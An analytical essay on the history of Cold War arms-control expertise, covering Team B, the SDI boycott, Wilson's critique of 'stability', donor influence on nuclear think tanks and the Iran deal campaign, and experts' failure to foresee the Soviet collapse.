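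Small differences in accuracy greatly change how many missiles survive an attack. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 350 metres, and an attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. If the accuracy is c metres and every warhead works, the chance that one warhead misses is roughly ½ raised to the power (350/c)². About 66 of the 1,000 missiles survive if the accuracy is 250 metres, and about 300 survive if it is 375 metres.

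Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. He also found that Soviet planners put most of their effort into surviving an attack, through mobile missiles, early-warning systems and radiation-resistant electronics. They dropped a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate. Even the CIA estimate that Team B attacked as complacent had overstated what the Soviet missiles could do.

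Some of Team B's reasoning was clearly poor even without evidence from the archives. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that when the outside experts found no sign of an undetectable Soviet system for hunting submarines, they took this as evidence that there might be one. The head of Air Force intelligence, who briefed them, had identified one site as a test centre for particle-beam weapons, but the Soviets were using it to test nuclear-powered rocket engines.

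Podvig worked at Stanford's Ford-endowed centre and published in *International Security*, so a sceptic might say that the arms controllers were judging their own work. But anyone can check his figures against Kataev's papers at the Hoover Institution. The journal had also published both sides of the argument in 1978, in articles by Fritz Ermarth and Raymond Garthoff.

The evidence only partly vindicates the people Pipes attacked. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. William Burr of the National Security Archive concluded from the interviews that Team B was wrong, but that the CIA's conventional analysts had also misunderstood Soviet thinking. Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to the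 inertia of the military industry, which neither Team B nor the theory of stability addressed in much detail. Pipes was right that Americans should study the Soviet Union on its own terms. NIPP's *From the Archives 5.1* (2025), a sympathetic reprint of extracts from Team B's report, argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified.

### Can a treaty make a country less safe?

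Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, and Angelo Codevilla, a former member of his staff, extended the attack from intelligence to treaties. They argued in *The Arms Control Delusion* (1987) that arms agreements restrain democracies more than dictatorships. In their view, an American president must persuade Congress to pay for weapons, and a treaty gives members of Congress a reason to refuse. They also thought the officials who negotiated a treaty had a reason to play down Soviet cheating, since it discredited their work. Wallop and Codevilla wanted missile defences instead of treaties.

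The Soviets did violate some agreements. In 1989 their foreign minister admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 treaty, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that Moscow had continued a biological weapons program it had promised to end. American satellites had spotted the radar in 1983, and after the Reagan administration complained, the Soviets eventually agreed to dismantle it. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the cheating went on for almost two decades. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against treaties that nobody can check, and weaker against Schelling's kind of arms control, which relied on each side's ability to retaliate rather than its goodwill.

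### The Star Wars boycott

Missile defence, the alternative Wallop and Codevilla preferred, led to the experts' most public fight with a government. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, which Bethe, Garwin and colleagues published in *Scientific American* in October 1984, argued that Reagan's program was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge to refuse research money from the program. By the next year about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the 20 leading physics departments. Most of the signers were university scientists rather than arms control specialists supported by foundation grants.

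The boycott did not stop the program, which found plenty of other researchers, and it gave officials an easy reason to ignore the scientists' technical objections. A physicist who has promised never to work on a system looks like an opponent of it, even if his calculations are right. The critics also made mistakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that made much of the technical case against the program, first estimated that a defence would need 2,400 laser satellites, then cut this to 800 and later about 300. Even 300 would have been extremely expensive, but Reagan's supporters could point out that the first estimate had been eight times too high.

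Scientists who criticised policy in public had lost access to government before. Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973. In Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, Frank von Hippel suggests that he probably did so largely because Garwin had publicly opposed his missile defence and a supersonic airliner while advising the government. Yet von Hippel also thinks that public opposition to putting nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate the 1972 treaty. If he is right, the scientists' public criticism also helped to bring about the treaty.

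The boycotters probably had little access left to lose. Pipes thought the scientists' dominance had ended when Reagan took office, four years before the pledge. Ashton Carter, a critic of missile defence, kept his standing. In a study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quoted in Commentary (1984), he concluded that the chance of protecting the American people was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. Seven years later he briefed the senators before the Nunn-Lugar vote, and in 1993 he joined the Pentagon. Officials seem to have forgiven a hostile answer to a question Congress had asked more easily than a public refusal to take part, though one career is thin evidence.

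### Myrdal's charge

Alva Myrdal represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for more than a decade. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the superpowers were managing the arms race together. Each made proposals it expected the other to reject. When they did agree, they limited what they no longer needed and stayed free to build what they wanted. The 1963 test ban, for example, moved testing underground. Such agreements helped the arms race continue by letting governments claim they were restraining it.

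Podvig's figures support her view of the 1972 limits on offensive missiles, which did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. Podvig also found that internal factors, not necessarily the agreements, limited the Soviet program.

An arms controller could reply that a partial limit is better than none, and that the 1972 treaty, by restricting missile defences, removed one reason for adding warheads to overwhelm them. Myrdal also directed her criticism mainly at the two governments, which had the power to make the deeper cuts that American professors could only recommend.

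Some of the experts' arguments did make it harder to ask for more. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noticed that people on the left who had doubted deterrence were becoming committed to it because they were using it to argue against missile defence. Dissent's *Missile Defense* objects to a different argument, that a government should wait until a defence has been shown to work. Anyone who says this concedes that a working defence would be welcome.

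### Where did "stability" come from?

Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) makes the left's case most fully. Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, disputes the usual story that strategists discovered the need for stability by thinking hard about nuclear weapons. He traces the language of deterrence to criminology, where it meant preventing crime through fear of punishment. Lawyers brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the Justice Department's criminal division, used the word in 1951 while arguing for thousands of atomic weapons.

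Stability was also a metaphor borrowed from economics and cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems such as thermostats, according to Labocine's profile of the author, *Benjamin Wilson*. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that strategists were already discussing how to protect retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability to justify it. They later applied the theory flexibly, and sometimes inconsistently, to policies they wanted for other reasons.

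Schelling's arithmetic about surviving forces can be right even if he took the idea of "stability" from economics. Wilson's point about inconsistency is harder to answer, because if experts can use the concept to defend almost any weapon, the concept does little to restrain them. The Committee on the Present Danger, for example, used the danger of exposed missiles to argue for building more.

### Development without deployment

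Wilson explains the inconsistency by looking at who employed the advisers. The scientists who counselled presidents and warned the public often also worked for weapons contractors or laboratories, and the public seldom knew it. He calls them "R&D elites" and says they disagreed about which weapons to deploy but always wanted more research and development. In *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, Matias (2026) calls this the doctrine of "development without deployment".

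An adviser who says that an interceptor does not work well enough to build, but that the research should continue, can oppose the Pentagon in public while the laboratory keeps its contract. When the laboratory produces a better interceptor a few years later, the argument starts again. Meanwhile, the rival country may prepare for the worst. Even von Hippel, who defends Bethe and Garwin, thinks that fear of missile defences drove both countries to put several warheads on each missile, although neither built a nationwide defence.

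Advisers can have honest reasons to recommend research without deployment. A government that stops research may be surprised by a rival's breakthrough, and it needs experts who understand a system to tell it when a contractor is exaggerating. A ban on deployment is also easier to verify than a ban on laboratory research, because satellites can count interceptors in a field. Wilson can fairly answer that these reasons also suited the advisers' employers.

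### Bethe and Garwin on trial

Bethe and Garwin are Wilson's most disputed example. In March 1968 they published an article in *Scientific American* criticising Sentinel, the Johnson administration's planned missile defence. The article became a model for scientists who wanted to challenge the government in public. According to Matias, Wilson shows that their first draft supported the system and that the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it. Wilson's later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how the two men had kept working privately for the policy they criticised.

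The *Bulletin* also ran four hostile replies. Those replying included von Hippel, who had worked with both physicists, and Tom Garwin, who is Richard Garwin's son. In another reply, *Responsibility in scholarship*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) checked several of Wilson's claims against a few of the documents Wilson cites. The president's science advisers had written in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" about Nike-Zeus, an early interceptor, but Wilson reported that there were valid arguments. Wilson also left out a 1965 panel report's warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".

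Bernstein's best evidence is a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, attacking Safeguard, Nixon's revised system. In it Garwin acknowledged that he had helped develop the concepts behind the system. Bernstein also knows of no evidence that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Garwin's admirers have never hidden his weapons work either. *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) lists the hydrogen bomb first among his contributions.

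The charge of concealment therefore looks weak for Garwin. It is stronger for Bethe, because Bernstein doesn't deny that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, but asks why Wilson assumes those ties shaped Bethe's views. Wilson says it is hard to know why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, and the suggestion that they "seem to have calculated" that they could criticise the Pentagon and remain insiders is a guess about motive. Other historians can't currently check much of the evidence, because the government has closed Bethe's papers for security reasons.

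Wilson and Bernstein disagree less about what the advisers recommended than about why. Bernstein suggests that the 1965 panel may have compromised by giving supporters of missile defence more research instead of the deployment they wanted, and he thinks the 1968 article left room for a light defence. That is close to development without deployment, though Bernstein explains it more kindly. Pipes had complained that people who attacked Team B's motives never asked whether its conclusions were true. The same objection applies here, because Bethe's consulting fees are not evidence of whether Sentinel would have worked.

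### Does the charge reach the foundations?

Wilson criticizes government and contractor money. A foundation may have its own preferences, but it doesn't sell missiles and loses nothing if its experts recommend closing a weapons laboratory. His book could therefore be read as a case for foundation grants. Harvard wanted Ford's endowment partly to escape the kind of dependence he describes, in which the government ordered the studies.

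But Ford gave much of its money to people who kept their government work, as Doty and Carnesale did while they ran Harvard's centre. If Wilson is right about such people, Ford also helped them choose and train the next generation at universities, where their students would look independent. A young fellow with no contracts of his own could still learn from them that serious people never propose to stop weapons research.

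Some foundation-funded work did challenge weapons development itself, so it doesn't fit the pattern of experts who always protect research. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan were meant to show that the superpowers could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have made new warheads much harder to develop. Randall Forsberg had come through Harvard's Ford-funded program, and her freeze campaign also demanded an end to testing, production and deployment.

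Foundations must also publish their grants, but professors could keep their consulting fees private. Readers could see that Ford supported a centre, but not who else was paying its staff. Ford could have required the centres it funded to disclose their staff's outside income, which would have left Wilson with less to uncover.

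## Did donors shape what the experts studied and said?

Suppose a physicist at a Washington think tank wants to study whether the United States could safely scrap its land-based missiles, and the company that makes those missiles donates to the think tank. The company could affect her work in four ways. It could give its money to another think tank, whose staff already believe the missiles are necessary. It could offer to pay her to study how to modernise the missiles instead. It could read her draft and press her to change the conclusion. Or it could do nothing, and she might drop the idea because her director is about to ask the company for another grant.

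Funders can influence researchers in ways that still leave them free to believe everything they publish. Experts accused of bias often reply that nobody told them what to write, which may well be true but only rules out pressure over their conclusions. Foundations can use all the other kinds of influence too, even though they don't sell missiles.

### Donors with a stake in the answer

In 2022 Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, published *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of stakeholder funding, which is research money from a body with a material interest in the conclusions. They started from several scholars' complaint that nuclear experts recycle a few old ideas and rarely take proposals for large changes seriously. Two of those scholars, Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, had suggested that this happens because institutions that support the existing nuclear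 order get money, political support and a hearing from officials, while institutions that oppose it do not.

Egeland and Pelopidas looked up the donors of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security. They also interviewed think tank analysts and people who managed grants for donors. They report in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary for general readers, that all 45 think tanks acknowledged receiving money from companies with nuclear weapons contracts, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both.

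That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the governments in question include allies that rely on American weapons as well as the nine countries that have their own. A Norwegian grant for a study of disarmament would apparently count. A think tank also counts whether such money makes up 1 or 60 per cent of its budget. The authors acknowledge that some of the 45 get only a small part of their income this way, and that most don't publish the exact size of each donation.

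Others have tried to add up the money. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) counted what nuclear weapons companies gave think tanks in 2020, and its researchers described the results in *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (2021), an article in the Quincy Institute's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft. ICAN (2023) later made a broader count. *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a Quincy Institute panel discussion, gave totals from a database of the leading American foreign policy think tanks.

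| Count | Donors | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAN | 21 companies with nuclear weapons contracts | 12 think tanks in four countries | $10 million in 2020 |
| ICAN | Such companies, nuclear-armed governments and their allies | 10 think tanks | $21–36 million in 2022 |
| Quincy Institute | Defence companies | Top US foreign policy think tanks | $35 million over five years |
| Quincy Institute | Foreign governments | The same | $110 million |
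| Quincy Institute | US government, mainly the Defense Department | The same | $1.5 billion |

ICAN and the Quincy Institute both criticise this kind of funding, and the Quincy Institute has its own donors, including the Koch and Soros foundations, who favour fewer American wars. Still, the totals come mostly from the think tanks' own disclosures, so they are more likely to be too low than too high. Going by these totals, governments seem to matter more than weapons makers, at least in the United States. None of the money is for nuclear research alone, so a missile maker's gift to a large think tank might pay for a conference on trade.

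### What the staff and the grant managers said

Outright censorship was rare, but the interviewees described some cases. A major funder got one analyst's whole project cancelled. At another think tank, analysts had to drop controversial material from a report and were told to write about terrorists rather than "government militarism", according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*.

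One former employee said his think tank went bankrupt when a government protected by another country's nuclear weapons suddenly withdrew its funding. The think tank had been questioning nuclear deterrence, and he was certain the reason was political. If he was right, this is the worst case in the study, but it also complicates the argument, because the government had presumably funded the critical work until then despite its own stake in deterrence. The withdrawal ruined the think tank because it depended so heavily on a single donor.

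Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and all thought it was a serious problem for the field. Sinclair's *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo* quotes one analyst who said you would "of course never propose" work that went against a funder's interests or worldview. Several analysts worried that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would frighten donors away.

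These admissions are fairly good evidence, because the analysts had nothing to gain by saying they hold back. They could still be wrong about the donors, since an analyst who avoids writing about disarmament for fear of offending a foundation or a ministry may never find out whether anyone there would have objected.

Some donors funded experts to discourage criticism, and their grant managers said so. One, at a company involved in making nuclear weapons, told Egeland and Pelopidas that he wasn't much interested in the research. The company wanted to improve its brand and hoped recipients would think twice before saying anything that could hurt it. A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed country said that funding potential critics was "a good option" for anyone who wanted to avoid a debate. Other donors wanted access to the conferences where officials and experts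 meet, and Egeland and Pelopidas accept that many sincerely wanted to advance knowledge.

Egeland and Pelopidas think donors have most influence through their choice of whom and what to fund. At the Quincy Institute panel, Pelopidas said that donors can have this influence even when analysts are sincere. If a think tank expects its donors to favour deterrence and hires people who favour it too, the analysts will mean what they say, but the money will still have affected what the public hears.

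### Forty-five out of forty-five

All 45 think tanks in the survey's sample took stakeholder money, so the survey has no comparison group. If 20 of them had taken none, their recommendations could be compared with those of the other 25. The money would look like a likely cause if the 20 had recommended much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than the others, but not if they had recommended the same modest changes.

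Think tanks might be cautious for other reasons. Pelopidas points out that they propose small adjustments, although Russia and the United States got rid of about 80 per cent of their arsenals in the decade after the mid-1980s. But think tanks want officials to read their reports, and officials may ignore a plan they consider impossible. Craig and Ruzicka's hypothesis includes political support and policy relevance as well as money, and the survey can't separate the three. A better test would check whether think tanks' recommendations changed after they gained or lost a contractor's support.

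The interviews show that donors have cancelled projects and that analysts have avoided subjects, which the survey cannot show. But people who agree to talk about conflicts of interest may be unusually unhappy with their employers, and their accounts do not show how many published conclusions would have been different without the money.

Think tanks contacted for the 2021 count defended themselves by pointing to their reports on arms control and their policies on intellectual independence. The reports are evidence against crude censorship but not against a narrow range of views, because most arms control leaves deterrence in place. The policies mainly protect analysts from orders. In Truthout's *Think Tanks as Lobbyists*, the journalist Brooke Williams, who had investigated foreign governments' gifts, acknowledged that the Brookings Institution had safeguards, but said scholars had told her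 that such gifts led to an unspoken agreement not to criticise the donor.

Funders with a stake in the results sometimes pay for research whose findings they can't have wanted. The Pentagon's Minerva program supported the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq led to more frequent and deadlier insurgent attacks nearby. The Pentagon didn't try to change his conclusion, and no one stopped him from presenting it to senior audiences. But after one talk, some listeners wanted to use this evidence against air strikes to help carry them out. They asked him to run the analysis in nearly real time, because insurgents who respond so predictably are easier to bomb. He refused.

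Egeland and Pelopidas nonetheless concluded that scholars and journalists should treat think tanks and university programs that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. It also seems inconsistent with their statement that they value and rely on the work of many of the think tanks they studied. Anyone who followed the advice would have to ignore sound research because of who funded the institution that produced it.

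Their more modest claim, that the money narrows the field as a whole, is plausible, and they have tried to avoid the problem in their own work. Pelopidas's program refuses money from weapons makers, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states and disarmament campaigners. The European Research Council, an EU body, paid for the study. But most EU members belong to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence, so even this money might not pass the broadest version of the authors' test.

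### Stability at low numbers

Franklin Long, who founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program, had a rule that he would take money from a foundation whose fortune came from a harmful business only after the founder had died. The rule makes some sense, since a dead founder can't complain to the university, but it does not protect scholars from the preferences of the foundation's staff.

Judith Reppy, of the Cornell program, and Catherine Kelleher organised a project on Global Zero, the idea of abolishing all nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Corporation grant to Kelleher helped start the project, which led to a course in Italy and a 2011 book, *Getting to Zero*. In 2015 they asked the MacArthur Foundation to support the next stage. The foundation's staff told them to change the subject from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They did, and MacArthur funded the work.

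MacArthur clearly set the topic here, though the account comes from the grantees' side. It doesn't seem to have asked for any particular finding. It could also have defended the change on intellectual grounds, since Schelling had explained why small arsenals may be unstable. Supporters of abolition have to explain how countries would get safely from thousands of nuclear weapons to a few, so MacArthur was asking two of them to work on one of the strongest objections to their position.

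But the new subject was narrower than the old one. Researchers studying stability at low numbers ask how two countries with, say, 100 weapons each could avoid war. They need not ask how those countries would give up their last 100, or how inspectors would catch a country that kept ten. Reppy and Kelleher could have written about those questions without a grant, but they would probably have had less time and fewer collaborators. Because MacArthur provided so much of the field's funding, its staff's view of what was realistic mattered much more than any one professor's.

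MacArthur later became more open to criticism of deterrence. In 2022 it set up a research network to rethink the theory and chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project to run it. MacArthur had funded that project for decades, mostly for work that took Cold War ideas about deterrence for granted. Harvard's scholars knew the theory well and may have been good critics of it. Still, a donor is less likely to get new answers if it gives a new question to the same people.

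### A hidden grant and a public resignation

The Smith Richardson Foundation helped pay for a book on Chechnya by Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell professor. He taught in the Peace Studies Program, which made him an unlikely ally for a conservative foundation, and there is no sign that it tried to change what he wrote. Nadia Schadlow, the program officer, asked him not to mention the grant. She later worked at the Pentagon and in the first Trump administration.

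It is unclear why she asked. The book's readers in 2002 couldn't consider whether the money had mattered, and they would not have guessed its source. Evangelista revealed the source himself many years later. Most authors never do, so nobody knows how common such requests are.

The donors to Yale's grand strategy program were alive and wanted a say in it. The program teaches students how leaders match large political aims to the means they have. Its main donors included Nicholas Brady, a former Treasury Secretary, and Charles Johnson, a mutual fund billionaire who gave Yale $250 million in 2013. The historian Beverly Gage, who took over the program in 2017, added social movements to a course better known for diplomacy and war. Brady complained after one of the program's teachers criticized Donald Trump in a newspaper article. The donors then pressed Yale to set up an advisory board that the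 original gift agreement had promised, and the proposed members included Henry Kissinger. Gage resigned as director in 2021, citing donor pressure.

The Yale donors were trying to influence who would teach, and through that what students would learn. The university had signed a contract that supported their position, then neglected it. Gage had also written a long magazine article in 2019 on how Koch money was reshaping the study of foreign policy.

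The public learned about the dispute partly because Gage could resign as director and remain a professor. A think tank analyst on a one-year contract would have risked her income by doing the same. The known cases of donor pressure therefore probably come disproportionately from people with secure jobs, who are also best able to resist it.

### The campaign for the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from economic sanctions. Congress could have blocked the agreement, and most Republicans wanted to. The Ploughshares Fund, which could lobby because it was a public charity, used its money and its network to support the deal.

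In describing the campaign for the Iran nuclear deal, Ploughshares Fund reported raising and giving out more than $11 million over five years. Its recipients included Brookings, RAND, the Atlantic Council and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The largest grantee in 2015 was J Street, a liberal Jewish lobbying group, which received over $575,000 for advocacy, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Coalition members met weekly in the fund's Washington office to plan advertisements, letters and petitions. After the deal survived in Congress, Ploughshares published an account called "How We Won", with a video thanking nearly 70 organisations.

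Ploughshares also gave $100,000 that year to National Public Radio (NPR) for reporting on nuclear weapons policy, including Iran's program. It had given NPR at least $700,000 over the previous decade.

Few people outside the field noticed until May 2016, when The New York Times Magazine published David Samuels's profile of Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama. Samuels asked about the many arms control experts who had praised the deal in the press. "We created an echo chamber," Rhodes replied. He added that the experts were saying things that supported what the White House had given them to say, and he named Ploughshares among the outside groups that had helped. Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported on the grant that NPR had received, in a story that the Press Herald carried.

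The fund's media grants angered opponents of the deal. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, called the fund's links to the media "tremendously troubling" and said NPR had refused to interview him. NPR told the Associated Press that it had no record of his requests, then confirmed that it had booked him for an interview in August 2015 and cancelled it. Hudson Institute's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber* presented the grants as part of the White House's campaign.

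Ploughshares Fund replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it had been promoting negotiations with Iran long before Obama took office and that it opposed his $1 trillion plan for new nuclear weapons. It said foundations commonly paid for coverage of neglected subjects and that its grants did not affect what NPR reported. It also accused Samuels of twisting quotes to fit his own story. Samuels had publicly opposed the deal. According to The American Conservative's *The Colossus and Ben Rhodes*, critics attacked the Times for not disclosing this to its readers.

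NPR (2016) then ran a review by its public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, whose office had examined 254 stories about the deal. She classed 118 as neutral. The other 136 quoted 160 people in favour and 102 against. NPR had interviewed Obama and Israel's prime minister, the deal's best-known foreign opponent, twice each. Jensen found no evidence that the donor had influenced any reporter.

We can't tell from those numbers whether the grant biased the coverage. Most arms control experts might have favored the deal anyway, because it limited a weapons program and allowed inspections. But Jensen found that a large share of the opposing voices came from Congress, so listeners could have thought that experts supported the deal and only politicians objected.

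She was more worried about the experts than about NPR's own grant. Many of the analysts who praised the deal on air had Ploughshares funding, and NPR didn't mention it. NPR interviewed Joseph Cirincione, the fund's president, at least twice in 2015 but told listeners only once that he ran one of its donors. NPR's rules for protecting its journalists were partly responsible. It keeps reporters from knowing much about its donors so that they won't feel pressure to please them, but a reporter who doesn't know that Ploughshares is a donor can't tell the audience.

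Ploughshares mostly seems to have chosen people who already agreed with it and helped them be heard. Rhodes's remark suggests that the White House supplied some of the arguments, but that is a criticism of the White House and the experts who repeated them, not evidence that a grant changed anyone's mind. The campaign could still mislead the public, because ten experts sound more convincing if listeners don't know that the same donor supports eight of them.

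### When is disclosure enough?

Ploughshares Fund had disclosed its grants in its *Annual Report 2015* (2015), which went online in December, five months before the Associated Press story. But hardly anyone who hears an interview has read the annual reports of the guest's donors. NPR's own report listed Ploughshares among its supporters without saying that the money was for nuclear coverage, and it left out two earlier grants.

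Disclosure works best when it accompanies the claim. If an announcer says that Cirincione's organisation is campaigning for the deal and also gives money to the station, a listener can discount his opinion or look for a source without that interest. NPR later set up a system for mentioning sensitive grants in related stories, according to Poynter (2018). Jensen wanted NPR to go further and consider refusing grants for reporting on specific, highly controversial issues.

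Disclosure can also be enough when outsiders can check the work. If a physicist estimates how many missiles would survive an attack, a rival with the same data can find mistakes in the estimate, whoever paid for it. Disclosure helps much less with judgements that are harder to check, such as whether Iran would keep its word.

The Quincy Institute found that more than a third of the leading American foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their donors. But Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the Quincy panel that foundations usually require grant applicants to list their other sources of support. As a young staff member, he used these lists mainly for reassurance, and worried less about recommending a grant if another foundation was already funding the applicant. A list of donors can therefore attract more money from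 funders who haven't checked the work themselves.

A list of donors cannot show which studies were never written. Readers of Reppy and Kelleher's work on low numbers of nuclear weapons could learn that MacArthur had paid for it, but not that the two had first proposed to study disarmament. Disclosure also helps little if nearly every institution has similar donors, because readers can then turn to few institutions with different ones.

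Specialists disagree about what would help. Estefanía Terán Valdez, of the organisation On Think Tanks, argued at the same panel that how money is given affects independence more than who gives it. Her organisation's survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries found that a fifth relied on one donor for at least 80 per cent of their income. She favours core support and a wider range of donors. Pelopidas thinks donors' conflicts of interest matter most. Each is probably right about a different part of the problem. Core support would have let Reppy and Kelleher keep working on their subject, but it would not have stopped a contractor's grantee from worrying about renewal. A wider range of donors would help little if they were all weapons makers.

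Some organisations avoid that conflict by refusing the money. The Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists took nothing from nuclear weapons producers in 2020. But the Arms Control Association still has a donor with strong views, Ploughshares, which wants to eliminate nuclear weapons. Scholars are freer if they can find another donor with different views, as Kelleher had when Carnegie paid for work on abolition a few years before MacArthur declined to.

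## What did the arms control experts overlook?

If money narrowed what nuclear experts were willing to study, people with other employers should have noticed things the experts missed. The biggest possible oversight is the end of the Cold War. Between 1985 and 1991, the Soviet Union changed its foreign policy, gave up control of its allies in Eastern Europe and collapsed. Most Americans paid to think about Soviet missiles had expected none of this.

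A reasonable complaint about the experts is that they hardly considered that the Cold War might end. It would be unfair to blame them for not predicting when. Archie Brown, a political scientist who specialises in Soviet politics, argues in Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026) that Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s had a choice and were not forced to give up because they couldn't keep pace with the West. If he is right, a great deal depended on what Mikhail Gorbachev decided, which no specialist could have calculated in 1984.

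### What *International Security* printed

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied nuclear weapons scientists, examined how *International Security*, the journal Paul Doty had founded at Harvard, treated the possible end of the Cold War in the late 1980s. In his chapter in *Cultures of Insecurity* (1999), edited by Weldes, Laffey and colleagues, he argued that the journal's contributors took the rivalry as fixed and debated how to manage it, so they hardly considered that it might end.

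There is at least one important exception. In the winter of 1987–88, almost two years before the Berlin Wall opened, the journal published Jack Snyder's *The Gorbachev Revolution* (1987), whose subtitle asked whether Soviet expansionism was waning. One article doesn't refute a claim about the journal's general outlook, but it shows that the editors were willing to publish work on the question.

Slow publication may also explain part of the pattern. By the 1980s the journal preferred long, reviewed research articles, which can take a year or more to write and revise. An author whose article appeared in early 1989 might have finished most of it before December 1988, when Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops in the Soviet armed forces. Newspapers could react faster. In March 1989 the Chicago Tribune ran Graham Allison's *If Not the Cold War, Then What?* (1989), which discussed how the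 United States and the Soviet Union might compete without going to war. Allison was an insider too, having helped lead the Harvard program when Carnegie funded it.

Gusterson's criticism also had a respectable sponsor, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. His chapter came out of an academy project that brought together about 30 scholars from political science, anthropology and cultural studies. The academy had also held the 1960 summer study where the theory of arms control took shape.

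### Experts who were almost right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting political experts' forecasts before Gorbachev came to power. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he said his first forecasting tournaments dated from the mid-1980s. Because he had recorded the predictions, he could compare them with what the same experts said later.

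Liberals and conservatives made different mistakes. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that liberals tended to see Gorbachev as a sincere reformer who could change the Soviet Union and hold it together for a while, while conservatives tended to think that the system could not be reformed and was losing its legitimacy. Gorbachev did bring reform, as the liberals expected, but the state then collapsed, which fit the conservatives' doubts about its legitimacy. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock, instead describes the conservatives as sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. The two descriptions may refer to different times or to different conservatives.

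Tetlock was struck most by how the experts explained Gorbachev afterwards. Few conservatives or liberals had predicted him. Conservatives said that Reagan's military build-up had forced Moscow to change, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was failing and a younger generation of leaders would have changed course anyway. Had a hardliner taken over instead, liberals could have blamed Reagan for provoking the Kremlin, and conservatives could have said that a dictatorship always produces another dictator. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people keep believing the same theory whatever happens.

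Haas proposed that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. Tetlock's results suggest that experts seldom notice when their beliefs have been undermined. But he studied political experts in general, and few of his questions concerned the stability of nuclear forces, so his findings don't show that arms controllers were worse than other people.

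In a book passage that Alf Duran Corner reproduces, Nate Silver explains that few people foresaw the Soviet collapse because doing so required believing both that Gorbachev really wanted reform and that the Soviet economy was in terrible shape. Liberals more often believed Gorbachev was sincere, while conservatives more often believed the economy was failing, so a person loyal to one political camp was unlikely to believe both.

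### Did outsiders do better?

The end of the Cold War surprised most intelligence agencies, journalists and policymakers, according to War on the Rocks, along with scholars as different as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz and the historian John Lewis Gaddis. Hawks who distrusted arms control did no better at predicting it. *Where's the Threat?*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, treated Gorbachev's new thinking as mostly propaganda, but counted his assurance that the Soviet Union would never give up socialism among its interesting points. Within a few years, Soviet socialism had ended and the country had dissolved.

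In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* (1999), the political scientist J. David Singer reviewed the groups that might have been expected to foresee the Soviet exit. He judged the intelligence agencies the worst, since they had the most money and existed to watch the Soviet Union. Area specialists and strategists mostly accepted the conventional view too.

Singer found some exceptions, mainly people who knew Soviet society at first hand. The dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay in 1970 asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. Singer also thought that West European scholars were less dogmatic than Americans, because they had more contact with Soviet colleagues and heard some of the dissenters. One such scholar, Archie Brown, told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, at a seminar in 1983 that Gorbachev was the most promising of the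 likely future leaders.

Some of these successes were partly luck. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring the Soviet Union down. In 1986 Singer himself had published a scenario in which the Cold War ended in 1988. The year was about right, but in his scenario the war ended after the United States fired nuclear missiles at East Germany and the Soviets chose not to retaliate. People had also been predicting the fall of the Soviet Union since 1917, and histories of the successful predictions mention few of the failed ones.

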